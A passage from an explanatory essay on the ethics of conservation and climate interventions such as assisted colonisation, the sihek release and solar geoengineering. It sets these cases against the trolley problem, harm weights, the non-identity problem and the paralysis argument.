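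Palmyra has room for only about 15 pairs of sihek, too few for a self-sustaining population. The Fish and Wildlife Service regards it as a temporary training site, where people can learn to release the birds before trying it on Guam.

Sihek eat only other animals, and on Palmyra they soon began to hunt spiders, geckos and crabs. By Thomson's test, this prey is more like the heavy man on the footbridge than the moorhens on Gough, because sihek could not live in the wild if their prey vanished. However, sihek in zoos eat animals too, so the release may hardly change how many die. The more serious worry is that an introduced species could wipe out a resident one. That loss would be a side effect, but it would come from a new threat, since the release does not redirect the snakes toward other animals. The Nature Conservancy expects minimal effects on Palmyra's native wildlife, and the Fish and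 Wildlife Service planned to monitor those effects.

### The risks of moving and of waiting

Introduced species have often done great damage, as the brown tree snake did on Guam. Discover Wildlife's *The ultimate meddling* gives the example of the American red squirrel, which people introduced to Newfoundland. The squirrel may have reduced the island's population of red crossbills by competing with them for food.

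Waiting can also lead to extinction. Conservationists considered taking the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small Australian bat, into captivity but thought it was too late, and the bat went extinct in 2009. Donal Smith of Monash University argued in an interview with Discover Wildlife that a calculated risk is better than extinction when other methods have failed or were never possible.

Few moves have been well documented, so researchers also use simulations. *Using ensemble modeling to predict the impacts of assisted migration* (2020) describes adding a new species to 1.5 million simulated ecosystems, each with 15 resident species. The new species established itself in 83 per cent of cases where the habitat was stable and of high quality. Moves caused an average of 0.6 extinctions, and 5 per cent of the successful ones caused four or more. These were local extinctions, so a real species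 lost in this way might survive elsewhere. But the results suggest that a few moves can be very harmful even when the average number of extinctions is low.

### How guidelines can favour inaction

The US National Park Service has a procedure for assessing the risks of moving a species, and suggests that managers could accept those risks if they have enough confidence in the assessment, no single important risk is too high, and the overall risk is not so high that they would probably regret the decision. Managers separately assess whether the species needs to move, and a proposal has to pass both assessments.

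Under a fixed limit on risk, a great need cannot make up for a risk that is slightly too high. Suppose two species pose the same risk to the residents of an island. One will almost certainly die out if it stays where it is, while the other is only in slight danger. If the risk exceeds the limit, managers must reject both moves. If they used a harm weight, w, instead, a large enough benefit could outweigh the risk.

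*Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013), published by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), tells planners to weigh the risks of a move against its expected benefits. It also recognises that the risks of both acting and not acting change with time. As a population shrinks, taking animals from it becomes more dangerous for those left behind, while the risk to the destination stays the same.

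But IUCN also advises against moving a species outside its native range if substantial uncertainty about the risks remains. It says planners should then look for alternatives, including doing nothing, since a declining species might adapt or shift its range without help, and inaction may sometimes carry a lower risk of extinction. This is true, but the guidelines do not advise against inaction when its risks are uncertain. They therefore favour leaving a species where it is whenever the dangers of moving it are unclear, however likely it is to die out.

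IUCN has good reasons for caution, since the harm from an introduction can be extreme, hard to foresee and slow to appear. But extinction is irreversible, and a rule against uncertain moves can prevent people from reducing the uncertainty. According to Discover Wildlife, scientists have few well-documented moves to learn from, which makes it harder to justify another.

In *Perceived Barriers to the Use of Assisted Colonization for Climate Sensitive Species*, a study of Hawaii, 21 of 22 conservation workers named ecological risk and uncertainty as a barrier. As many named cost and a lack of expertise, so fear of doing harm was not the only problem. Eighteen mentioned resistance within institutions, but only six mentioned public perceptions.

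US law was another obstacle for the sihek. The Fish and Wildlife Service could release a species outside its historical range only if it found that the original habitat was "irreversibly altered or destroyed". Guam's forests still stand, and people may one day control the snakes, but the agency decided that the damage counted as irreversible because it would last long enough to threaten the species' survival. Three months later, a regulation in the Federal Register (2023) made such releases easier to justify by including habitat in irreversible decline from threats such as climate change or invasive species. It also required officials to consider harm to the ecosystem that receives the animals.

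### Counting the species that would survive

D'Andrea, Barabás and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Risk–Benefit Analysis for Assisted Colonization*, propose a rule that gives equal weight to the risks of action and inaction. They would recommend moving a species only if more species would survive worldwide as a result than if people did nothing.

Planners would first use seven qualitative criteria to identify the obvious cases. They could approve a move that was clearly low in risk and high in benefit, and reject one that was clearly high in risk or low in benefit. For the remaining cases, they would estimate how likely the relocated species was to make each resident species disappear from the area.

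D'Andrea and colleagues want to base these estimates on community ecology, the study of how species that live together affect one another. One possible method is ensemble modelling, which the 2020 simulations used. Researchers build many model versions of an ecosystem that fit what they know about it, add the newcomer to each, and record how often each resident species dies out. The 2020 study used invented ecosystems, but a real decision would require information about the actual residents. D'Andrea and colleagues offer a plan for developing a system to make these estimates.

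The planners would then have to work out which local losses would also be global ones. A lizard species that disappears from one island is lost globally only if it lives nowhere else.

In an invented example, moving a species cuts its risk of extinction from 0.9 to 0.3 but adds 0.02 to the risk for each of ten resident species that live nowhere else. The expected gain (S) is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 species, and the expected loss (H) is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. On average, 100 such moves would save 60 species and destroy 20. D'Andrea and colleagues' rule, which is equivalent to S > wH with w = 1, would allow the move. Someone who gives more weight to extinctions that people cause would also allow it if their w was below 3.

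The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Invented case | Expected gain | Expected loss | Move passes if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Five of the ten residents also live safely elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Added risk to each resident is 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Species' own risk falls only from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The residents face the same danger in the top and bottom rows, so a manager who considered only the risks of moving would treat those cases alike. D'Andrea and colleagues would approve the top case and reject the bottom one.

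As with the screwworm, a w close to 1 seems reasonable when the only losses are species. But an introduced species might ruin a farmer's crops without driving any species to extinction. The farmer has a claim against people who harm him, so planners should assess that harm separately and give it a higher weight. IUCN likewise asks planners to balance the conservation benefit against harm to human interests.

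An average can also hide how bad the worst outcome would be. If the ten residents in the original example face independent risks, there is about an 18 per cent chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing them all. Alternatively, there might be a 2 per cent chance that the newcomer wipes out all ten and a 98 per cent chance that it harms none. The expected loss is 0.2 in both cases, but a cautious planner could accept the first risk and refuse the second. *Decision-making under uncertainty for species introductions into ecological networks*, by Van Kleunen, Peterson and colleagues, presents a framework that uses the links between species to predict worst cases, compare likely outcomes and help people decide when to collect more data before acting.

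A species may decline while planners collect more data. Suppose planners in the original example wait ten years, and their research lets them halve the risk to residents by choosing a better site. Meanwhile the species has dwindled, so moving it now cuts its risk only from 0.9 to 0.6. The expected gain falls to 0.3 and the expected loss to 0.1. The move still passes for any w below 3, but it now adds 0.2 species on average instead of 0.4. Waiting would make more sense if the research had a good chance of showing that the move was a mistake.

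### Moving whole communities of species

Most proposals for assisted colonisation aim to save particular species. In *Revisiting the case for assisted colonisation under rapid climate change*, Gardner and Bullock (2025) argue that people will have to move species on a massive scale to keep ecosystems working. They use the forests of Great Britain as a thought experiment.

After the last ice age, plants and animals spread north into Britain over a land bridge. The sea had covered it by about 9,000 years ago. The warming climate is pushing species north again, and by 2050 London may have a climate like Barcelona's today. Birds, many flying insects and plants with seeds that travel on the wind can cross the water, but most land mammals, reptiles, amphibians and soil organisms cannot. As Britain's present forest species die out, too few others will arrive to replace them. Gardner and Bullock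 fear that the forests could eventually collapse, and people would lose the carbon storage and flood protection that the forests provide.

Gardner and Bullock therefore propose bringing over trees from the mainland, along with the fungi, invertebrates and other species that live with them. Planners could choose these from forests that already have the climate expected in Britain. Gardner and Bullock call such species "near natives" and expect them to fit in better than species from distant continents. They think the same approach may be necessary on the mainland, because farmland and roads have split many habitats into isolated patches.

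Present rules leave little room for moving mainland species to Great Britain. IUCN defines assisted colonisation as a way to prevent extinction, but many of these species are common. British law makes it an offence to release an animal that is "not normally resident" in Great Britain, but has no equivalent offence for leaving a forest to decline.

D'Andrea and colleagues' rule would not support most of these moves either. Moving a common European beetle to Britain saves no species from global extinction, so the expected gain is zero unless the beetle helps some other threatened species survive. When the gain is zero, even a tiny risk to a species found only in Britain would rule out the move, though the beetle might help keep a forest alive. The rule suits the sihek much better. To judge Gardner and Bullock's proposal, planners would also have to count benefits such as carbon storage and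 flood protection.

They would also need to use the forest Britain would have in a hotter climate as the baseline, not the one it has now. Suppose a woodland plant has a 70 per cent chance of dying out if nobody intervenes and an 80 per cent chance if mainland species are introduced. The introduction adds 10 percentage points to its risk. If the plant disappears, many people will blame the introduced species entirely, as people blamed cloud seeders for storms that would have struck anyway.

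### Can anyone predict which species will become invasive?

Some invasion biologists reject assisted colonisation because they do not trust the risk assessments. An introduced species' effects depend on how it interacts with species it has never met, which may have evolved no defence against it. If nobody can predict these interactions, the figure of 0.02 in the example is a guess, and a sum of ten such guesses is no more reliable.

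Supporters have two main replies, which *Conservation in the face of climate change* summarises. The species that most need help tend to lack the traits of successful invaders, and climate change will probably alter ecosystems more than the newcomers do. The first reply is fairly convincing for slow-spreading species with specialised needs, but less so for common mainland species that people would choose because they should thrive in Britain's future climate. The second is a good reason not to assume that inaction is safe, but a heat-stressed forest may be less able to cope with a harmful newcomer.

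Choosing near natives would probably reduce the risk, but it would not remove it. The red squirrel came to Newfoundland from the same continent and may still have harmed the crossbills. The total risk also grows with the number of moves. If each species had a 2 per cent chance of becoming seriously invasive, and the risks were independent, moving 100 species would carry an 87 per cent chance of at least one serious invasion. Planners who approved each move separately could therefore accept a total risk that they would have refused if they had considered the moves together.

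Gardner and Bullock expect unforeseen consequences and suggest adaptive management, which means changing the plan as results come in. This works only if people notice harm while they can still do something about it. The IUCN wants every project to have an exit strategy, which may involve removing the organisms. Removal is realistic for nine kingfishers with radio trackers on an atoll more than 230 kilometres from the nearest land. Nobody could remove a soil fungus once it had spread through the forests of southern England, so planners should require much stronger evidence before they release one.

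## Where large interventions differ from the trolley problem

The bystander at the switch has only two options, and he knows who will die if he pulls it and who will die if he doesn't. He decides once, and nobody else can intervene. These conditions rarely hold for people who plan to change a climate or an ecosystem. Culbertson's (2018) student essay *Errors of Omission, Commission, and Emission* compares solar geoengineering to a trolley problem in which nobody knows exactly what lies along either track.

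### Small risks to many people

An absolute ban on killing innocent people is easy to apply when an act is certain to kill someone, but almost any act might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. Banning every act that might kill would forbid most of ordinary life, while banning only acts that are certain to kill would let someone set off a bomb that had a 99 per cent chance of killing a crowd.

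Absolutists could instead forbid acts whose chance of killing exceeds some limit, such as 0.1 per cent. It is hard to say why the limit should be 0.1 per cent and not 0.2, and even harder to say how risks should add up. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine two skiers who are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He believes he should shoot a skier who means to kill but must never shoot an innocent one, and he cannot tell whether either skier means to kill.

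Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, and each skier has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so the marksman may shoot either of them. The chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8 per cent, so he breaks the rule if he kills both with a single bullet, but apparently keeps it if he uses two.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) that the limit should apply to the risk each person bears rather than the total risk. The marksman may then shoot both skiers however many bullets he uses. But Huemer points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that such a limit favours exposing many people to risks just below it over exposing one person to a risk just above it, even if some of the many are sure to suffer.

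Planetary interventions involve this kind of risk. The table compares an invented cooling programme with an invented spillway under two limits. Each person's added risk of death may not exceed 1 in 10,000, and expected deaths (the number of people exposed multiplied by the risk to each) may not exceed 100.

| | Cooling programme | Spillway |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 5 billion | 2,000 |
| Added risk of death for each | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
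| Expected deaths caused (H) | 5,000 | 20 |
| Limit on each person's risk | Passes | Fails |
| Limit on expected deaths | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths prevented (S) | 50,000 | 60 |
| Passes S > wH if w is below | 10 | 3 |

The limit on each person's risk protects the people below the spillway from facing a high risk for the sake of others, which fits Quinn's argument about rights. But it would allow the cooling programme to kill any number of people if enough people shared the risk. The limit on expected deaths prevents this, but would let a government put all the risk on one village. Neither limit depends on how many lives a project would save.

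Using the harm weight, w, instead avoids these difficulties. Seth Lazar similarly argues in *In Dubious Battle* for fitting the ethics of killing into decision theory rather than using limits. Someone who thinks it unfair to concentrate danger on a few people could give a higher w to risks above 1 in 10,000.

Even absolutists can adopt a version of this approach. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units in total, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but saving enough of them can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of one. This can permit the drive to the airport, but not the cooling programme, which is practically certain to kill someone. Nor would it permit a criminal justice system, since any large one will eventually imprison innocent people,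 so a government that followed absolutism strictly could hardly govern.

The victims of the cooling programme also cannot be identified in advance, unlike the workman on the side track. This matters to contractualists, who think that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Before the programme begins, each of the 5 billion people might accept an extra risk of 1 in a million in exchange for a reduction in other risks ten times as large. People accept similar bargains when they cycle to the shops to save time. But afterwards, about 5,000 families will have lost someone, and they may not think the small reduction in everyone else's risk justifies their loss.

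Judging the bargain in advance seems more reasonable when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit. If the city gets all the protection, the people below the spillway bear the added risk without any benefit. Sven Ove Hansson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, would allow exposing someone to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A spillway could meet this condition if the region's other flood defences protected the 2,000 people below it enough to outweigh their added danger.

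### More options, more agents and more time

As Holstein objected, governments can cut emissions, a third option that the bystander lacks. They can also choose how much to intervene, whereas a railway switch has only two positions. The next table divides a hypothetical cooling programme into three steps and gives deaths per 100,000 people a year.

| Cooling | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Step passes if w is below |
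|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.5°C | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Second 0.5°C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third 0.5°C | 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| All 1.5°C | 6 | 3 | 2 |

If the choice were all or nothing, a consequentialist would accept the whole programme, even though its last step kills more people than it saves. Someone with a w of 3 would reject it, but the first step easily meets their standard. They would disagree much less if they could choose how much of the programme to carry out, because both would accept the first half degree.

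The bystander's decision also determines what happens to the trolley, whereas a government that decides against injecting aerosols cannot be sure that others will do the same. Suppose injection would do more harm than good, and each of the ten governments capable of it has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If any of them can start alone, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. If only two can go ahead against strong opposition, the chance falls to 19 per cent.

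A government therefore has a reason to seek other governments' agreement even when its own evidence favours acting. But requiring all ten to agree creates the opposite danger. If injection would do more good than harm, and each government independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will block it. The real chances would probably be lower, because governments read many of the same studies and their mistakes would not be independent. Requiring a large majority would reduce both dangers.

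A trolley passes the switch once, but aerosol injection would need flights every year for decades. If each year's flights added 1 in 50,000 to a person's risk of death, they would stay within an annual limit of 1 in 10,000, but the total added risk would exceed that figure in the sixth year. Planners should therefore judge the risk of the whole programme, as they should when they move 100 species. But unlike the bystander, governments that decide every year can change course when they learn something new.

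### Harmed compared with what?

The bystander's baseline is obvious, but governments could compare the results of injection with the climate before industrial emissions, the present climate, or the future climate without injection. The table makes these comparisons for harvests in two invented regions, in tonnes per hectare. After injection, the harvest is 3.0 tonnes in the region that warming would damage and 3.1 tonnes in the region that warming would help.

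| Baseline | Region that warming would damage | Region that warming would help |
|---|---|---|
| Climate before industrial emissions | 4.0, so a loss of 1.0 | 3.0, so a gain of 0.1 |
| Present climate | 3.5, so a loss of 0.5 | 3.2, so a loss of 0.1 |
| Future climate without injection | 2.5, so a gain of 0.5 | 3.6, so a loss of 0.5 |

Farmers in the region that warming would damage could say that injection has harmed them, because their harvests are smaller than today's. The governments behind it could answer that they have partly rescued the farmers, who would have harvested even less without it. In the other region, the governments could say that harvests are slightly better than before industrialisation, and the farmers could reply that they would have harvested half a tonne more without injection.

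Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, helps clarify such disputes by separating whether someone is in a harmed condition from whether a given act harmed them. A harmed condition can mean either suffering or having lost well-being, and an act can harm someone by making a difference to that condition or by contributing causally to it. In the region that warming damages, the farmers are in a harmed condition, but emissions caused their loss and injection reduced it. In the other region, injection caused the fall from 3.2 to 3.1 tonnes, because harvests would otherwise have risen.

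Governments deciding whether to begin injection should compare the futures with and without it, since they can't choose to have the old climate back. The judge in the downstream Houston case used a similar baseline when he asked what would have happened if the gates had stayed closed. But the climate before industrial emissions is a better baseline for deciding what large emitters owe. By that standard, the farmers in the damaged region have lost a full tonne, and emitters still owe them for it even if injection prevents a further half-tonne loss.

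The present climate is the easiest baseline to observe and probably the most misleading. Anyone who uses it will blame injection for warming that would have been worse without injection, as in Willoughby's example of the seeded hurricane. If the baseline is instead the future without injection, a government that wants to inject has a motive to exaggerate how bad that future would be.

### People who would not otherwise exist

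These comparisons assume that the same farmers would live in each possible future. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that who comes to exist depends on exactly when their parents conceive. MacAskill and Mogensen explain in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019) that a difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. They expect that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an everyday act also owed their existence to it. A programme that changed the weather everywhere would have this effect much sooner, because it would alter when people travelled, worked and went to bed. Within about a century, nearly everyone alive might owe their existence to it.

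This creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose governments begin injection in 2040, and in 2100 it causes a drought that ruins a farmer born in 2065. If they had never begun, this farmer would not exist. On a common view, an act harms someone only if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. On that view, the governments have not harmed the farmer, as long as his life is worth living.

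The same reasoning removes the benefits, because a woman born in 2065 who escapes a deadly heatwave would not have existed without the intervention. Both S and H would then shrink toward zero as new generations replaced the people alive in 2040. This is hard to believe, since it would mean that governments in 2040 could ignore how the climate affected people in 2150.

A consequentialist can avoid the problem by comparing how well people live in each future, whoever they are. The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns harm to particular people, so its defenders need a different answer. MacAskill and Mogensen note that many defenders reject the view that harm requires making someone worse off. On Unruh's account, suffering is a harmed condition even when the sufferer would not otherwise have existed, and an act can harm someone by contributing to that suffering. Suppose a company buries toxic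 waste, and its lorry traffic changes which children are born nearby. If the waste later poisons one of those children, it would be absurd for the company to defend itself by saying that she would not have existed without its lorries.

The non-identity problem also affects some interventions more than others. The haze from injection is short-lived, so the drought of 2100 results from flights in the late 2090s, when the farmer was already in his thirties. Without those flights, he would still have existed and would have had rain. He can therefore complain about the recent flights even if harming someone requires making them worse off. A person harmed by carbon dioxide emitted a century ago, or by a gene drive released before she was born, cannot use this argument.

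### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen use the same facts about conception to challenge the doctrine of doing and allowing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly everything people do eventually changes who is born.
2. Those who are born as a result will cause some deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent others.
3. People have no reason to expect their acts to cause fewer such deaths than they prevent, or more.
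4. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, and an equal benefit to someone else does not make up for it.
5. These distant effects are so large that they outweigh the ordinary reasons for acting.
6. People should therefore do as little as possible.

For example, someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom may conceive a child later that day. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal. About one motorist in a hundred is therefore involved in a fatal accident. If the shopping trip eventually changes the identities of thousands of motorists, it will lead to dozens of fatal accidents and prevent about as many.

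They compare a shopping trip to a gamble with a pair of enchanted dice. A roll below average saves someone's life, and any other roll kills someone. The roller gets a dollar either way. Most people who accept constraints on harming would refuse to roll, yet going shopping seems to be the same kind of gamble with far more lives. In the formula, S and H are equal, so the trip fails for any w above 1. Someone who stays at home only allows the road deaths that the trip would have prevented.

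MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and present it as a problem for the doctrine, not as advice. Nye had argued similarly from chaos theory in 2014 that such effects undermine every plausible non-absolute constraint on harming. Opponents of geoengineering cannot use this argument against geoengineering alone, because building a sea wall or holding a climate conference also changes who is born.

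### Can the doctrine escape paralysis?

The shopper can't know who will die, but she can know that some people will, so she isn't excused by the principle that people are not responsible for harm they cannot foresee. Unruh compares her to someone who spills an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. The spill is wrong even though nobody can say when the poison will appear or whom it will affect.

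Harm is not much easier to excuse because it comes through a long chain of events or through other people's choices. In one of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, pressing a button starts a machine with millions of unknown parts, which ends up killing a member of the audience. The person who presses the button has clearly killed someone. In another case, an arms dealer can sell weapons to a brutal dictator who would otherwise buy them from a competitor. MacAskill and Mogensen think the dealer should refuse, even though the dictator would do the killing. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse a harmful injection programme merely by saying that a rival was about to start an identical one.

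The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might apply only to harm that people intend, as an end or as a means. The shopper intends no deaths, so she may go out. This avoids paralysis, but it would also permit someone to drive over one person on the way to rescuing five. It would set w at 1 for nearly every flood diversion and injection programme, because their victims die as a side effect, and so remove most of the case for treating these interventions differently from inaction.

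The post also suggests that people may object more to harm when they can see or touch the victim, and hardly at all when the victims are distant and unknown. If so, the shopping trip seems innocent only because its victims are out of sight, which is a poor reason for ignoring them. This may explain part of people's reactions, but it does not explain Quinn's and Woollard's arguments, which depend on what belongs to the victim and not on whether anyone can see him.

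Unruh's reply relies on how risks look in advance. Suppose a rock on the railing of a motorway bridge is likely to fall soon, and Ann swaps it for an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If it kills a driver, Ann will have helped to cause a death that might not otherwise have happened. But she has not increased anyone's risk, so this seems much less serious than placing a rock on an empty railing. Everyday errands are similar, because they are as likely to prevent any given person's death as to cause it. In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores the view that in such cases the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On that view, w would be 1 for these effects, and the paralysis argument would fail.

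MacAskill and Mogensen object to judging harm by the risks people face beforehand. They describe a community that considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Buying the ambulance would make everyone in the community more likely to live, but most people would think the purchase wrong. Unruh replies that the ambulance still increases everyone's risk of being run over, and that reducing a different risk does not cancel that increase.

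Her answer may also count against a flu vaccine, which increases a child's risk of one harm while reducing a larger risk of another. Refusing the vaccine for that reason looks like a mistake. A better explanation might be that the ambulance will have to run over someone to save others who are already on board, whereas each child gets the vaccine for his or her own protection. Either way, this problem does not affect the shopper, because these distant effects do not increase anyone's risk of any kind of harm.

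Unruh's idea also helps distinguish between the effects of large interventions. Any programme that alters the weather will change the timing and path of later storms, so some towns will suffer storms that would have missed them. If nobody can predict which towns, and no town's risk has gone up, deaths from these storms need no extra weight. But if injection predictably shifts the rain belt away from a region, people there face a higher risk of famine, and their deaths should count for more.

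MacAskill and Mogensen instead prefer to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction or limiting climate change, because the benefits might be large enough to justify the unforeseen harms. But *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this does not solve the problem, because an act that made a long human future more likely would also lead to vast numbers of harms that would not have happened if humanity had died out. The post adds that having a child raises the same problem as driving to the shops, yet most people who accept constraints on harming see nothing wrong with having children. This gives them a reason to doubt the paralysis argument, though it does not show which step is mistaken.

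### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

People who see no moral difference between acts and omissions can still have good reasons to be cautious. Suppose a gene drive that nobody could recall has an 80 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing 300 units of harm. Releasing it now is worth 80 − 60 = 20 units on average. If five years of contained trials would show which outcome to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72 units, because scientists would release the drive only if it was safe. Waiting is better unless the delay would reduce the benefit by more than three-quarters.

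If scientists could recall the mosquitoes quickly and limit the harm to 30 units, releasing them now would be worth 74 units and there would be no reason to wait. The calculation sets w at 1 throughout. Waiting is valuable in the original case because scientists can learn in the meantime and a mistake would be permanent.

Inaction can also have permanent effects. The Christmas Island pipistrelle died out before anyone took it into captivity, and a child's death from malaria during five years of trials is as irreversible as the extinction of a mosquito species. Delay is also less useful when nobody is using the time to learn. Solar geoengineering is partly reversible, because the haze would soon clear but a sudden stop would bring back the warming. Governments could make stopping easier by starting with a small amount of cooling and continuing to cut emissions.

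Latombe and colleagues mention another reason for caution, known as Chesterton's fence: people should not remove a fence until they know why someone put it there. Nobody designed an ecosystem, but its species have adapted to one another over a long time, and a species that seems useless may have effects nobody has noticed. This is a reason to investigate before removing a species, but a weaker reason to protect one that arrived recently, such as the mice on Gough. Latombe and colleagues also warn that risk-averse managers often leave things as they are, even when that has the worst expected results.

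The precautionary principle can support either action or inaction, depending on its wording. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is plainly a reason to cut emissions early, and supporters of injection could try to use it too. A stricter version forbids any new activity until those proposing it show that it is safe. That version doesn't require anyone to show that inaction is safe, so it assumes the difference between acts and omissions that is in dispute.

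Under a neutral version of the principle, governments would choose the option with the least bad worst case. For injection, they would have to compare a sudden stop after decades of flights with the worst that unchecked warming could do. Which is worse is far from obvious, and depends on how much cooling they plan and how well they could guard against a sudden stop. The principle is more useful for choosing between kinds of intervention. Releasing sterile male mosquitoes, for instance, has a much milder worst case than releasing a gene drive that spreads without limit.

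### Are trolley cases too unrealistic?

In *Revisiting External Validity* (2014), Bauman, McGraw and colleagues doubt that psychologists can learn much about ordinary moral judgment from trolley cases. They argue that people find the cases funny, that the events hardly ever happen, and that the cases may not engage the same mental processes as real moral problems. In their survey of undergraduates, 63 per cent said they had laughed at least a little at the footbridge case, and 33 per cent at the switch case. People also rated trolley cases as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion or gay marriage.

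Disbelief in the scenario is more worrying than laughter, which does not make someone's answer wrong. Joshua Greene and colleagues let participants in two studies report that they could not take the scenario seriously, and 5 per cent did so in one study and 12 per cent in the other. After the researchers removed those people, doubts about whether the described act would work still influenced the others' choices. A participant who refuses to push the heavy man may not believe that his body would stop a trolley.

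Earlier research had found that people with strong moral convictions are uncomfortable around those who do not share them. Bauman and colleagues saw this pattern in the trolley cases only among the minority of participants who found the story realistic. Most participants therefore seem to have treated the cases more as puzzles than as moral disputes. The experiment with live mice also supports Bauman and colleagues' concern, because answers to trolley questions did not predict who would press the button.

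However, they do not object to studying choices between harming a few and letting many suffer. They recommend putting these choices in believable settings, for example one where a natural resource manager must harm some animal or plant populations to protect another species. They aim their criticism at psychologists who want to predict behaviour. Philosophers use trolley cases to find out which principles fit people's considered judgments, and for that purpose it matters little how rarely such cases occur.

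The best defence of simplified cases is that they let people change one thing at a time. Kamm's case puts five people on each track, so it can show whether doing harm matters in itself. A real flood never threatens two identical towns, and people judging one also think about property prices, warnings and who runs the government. Bauman and colleagues themselves compare simplified cases to fruit flies, which are useful for studying human genes, because DNA works in much the same way in both species, but not human bones. Similarly, a trolley case is useful only if the feature it isolates works the same way in the real decision.

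Researchers could test whether cases as crude as those of Latombe and colleagues meet this condition. They could give some people the case of the beavers and the diverted river, and others the same choice written up as a wildlife manager's report, with maps, costs and an uncertain forecast. If changing the numbers or the method shifted both groups' answers in the same way, the simplified case would be a reasonable guide to how people judge the real one.
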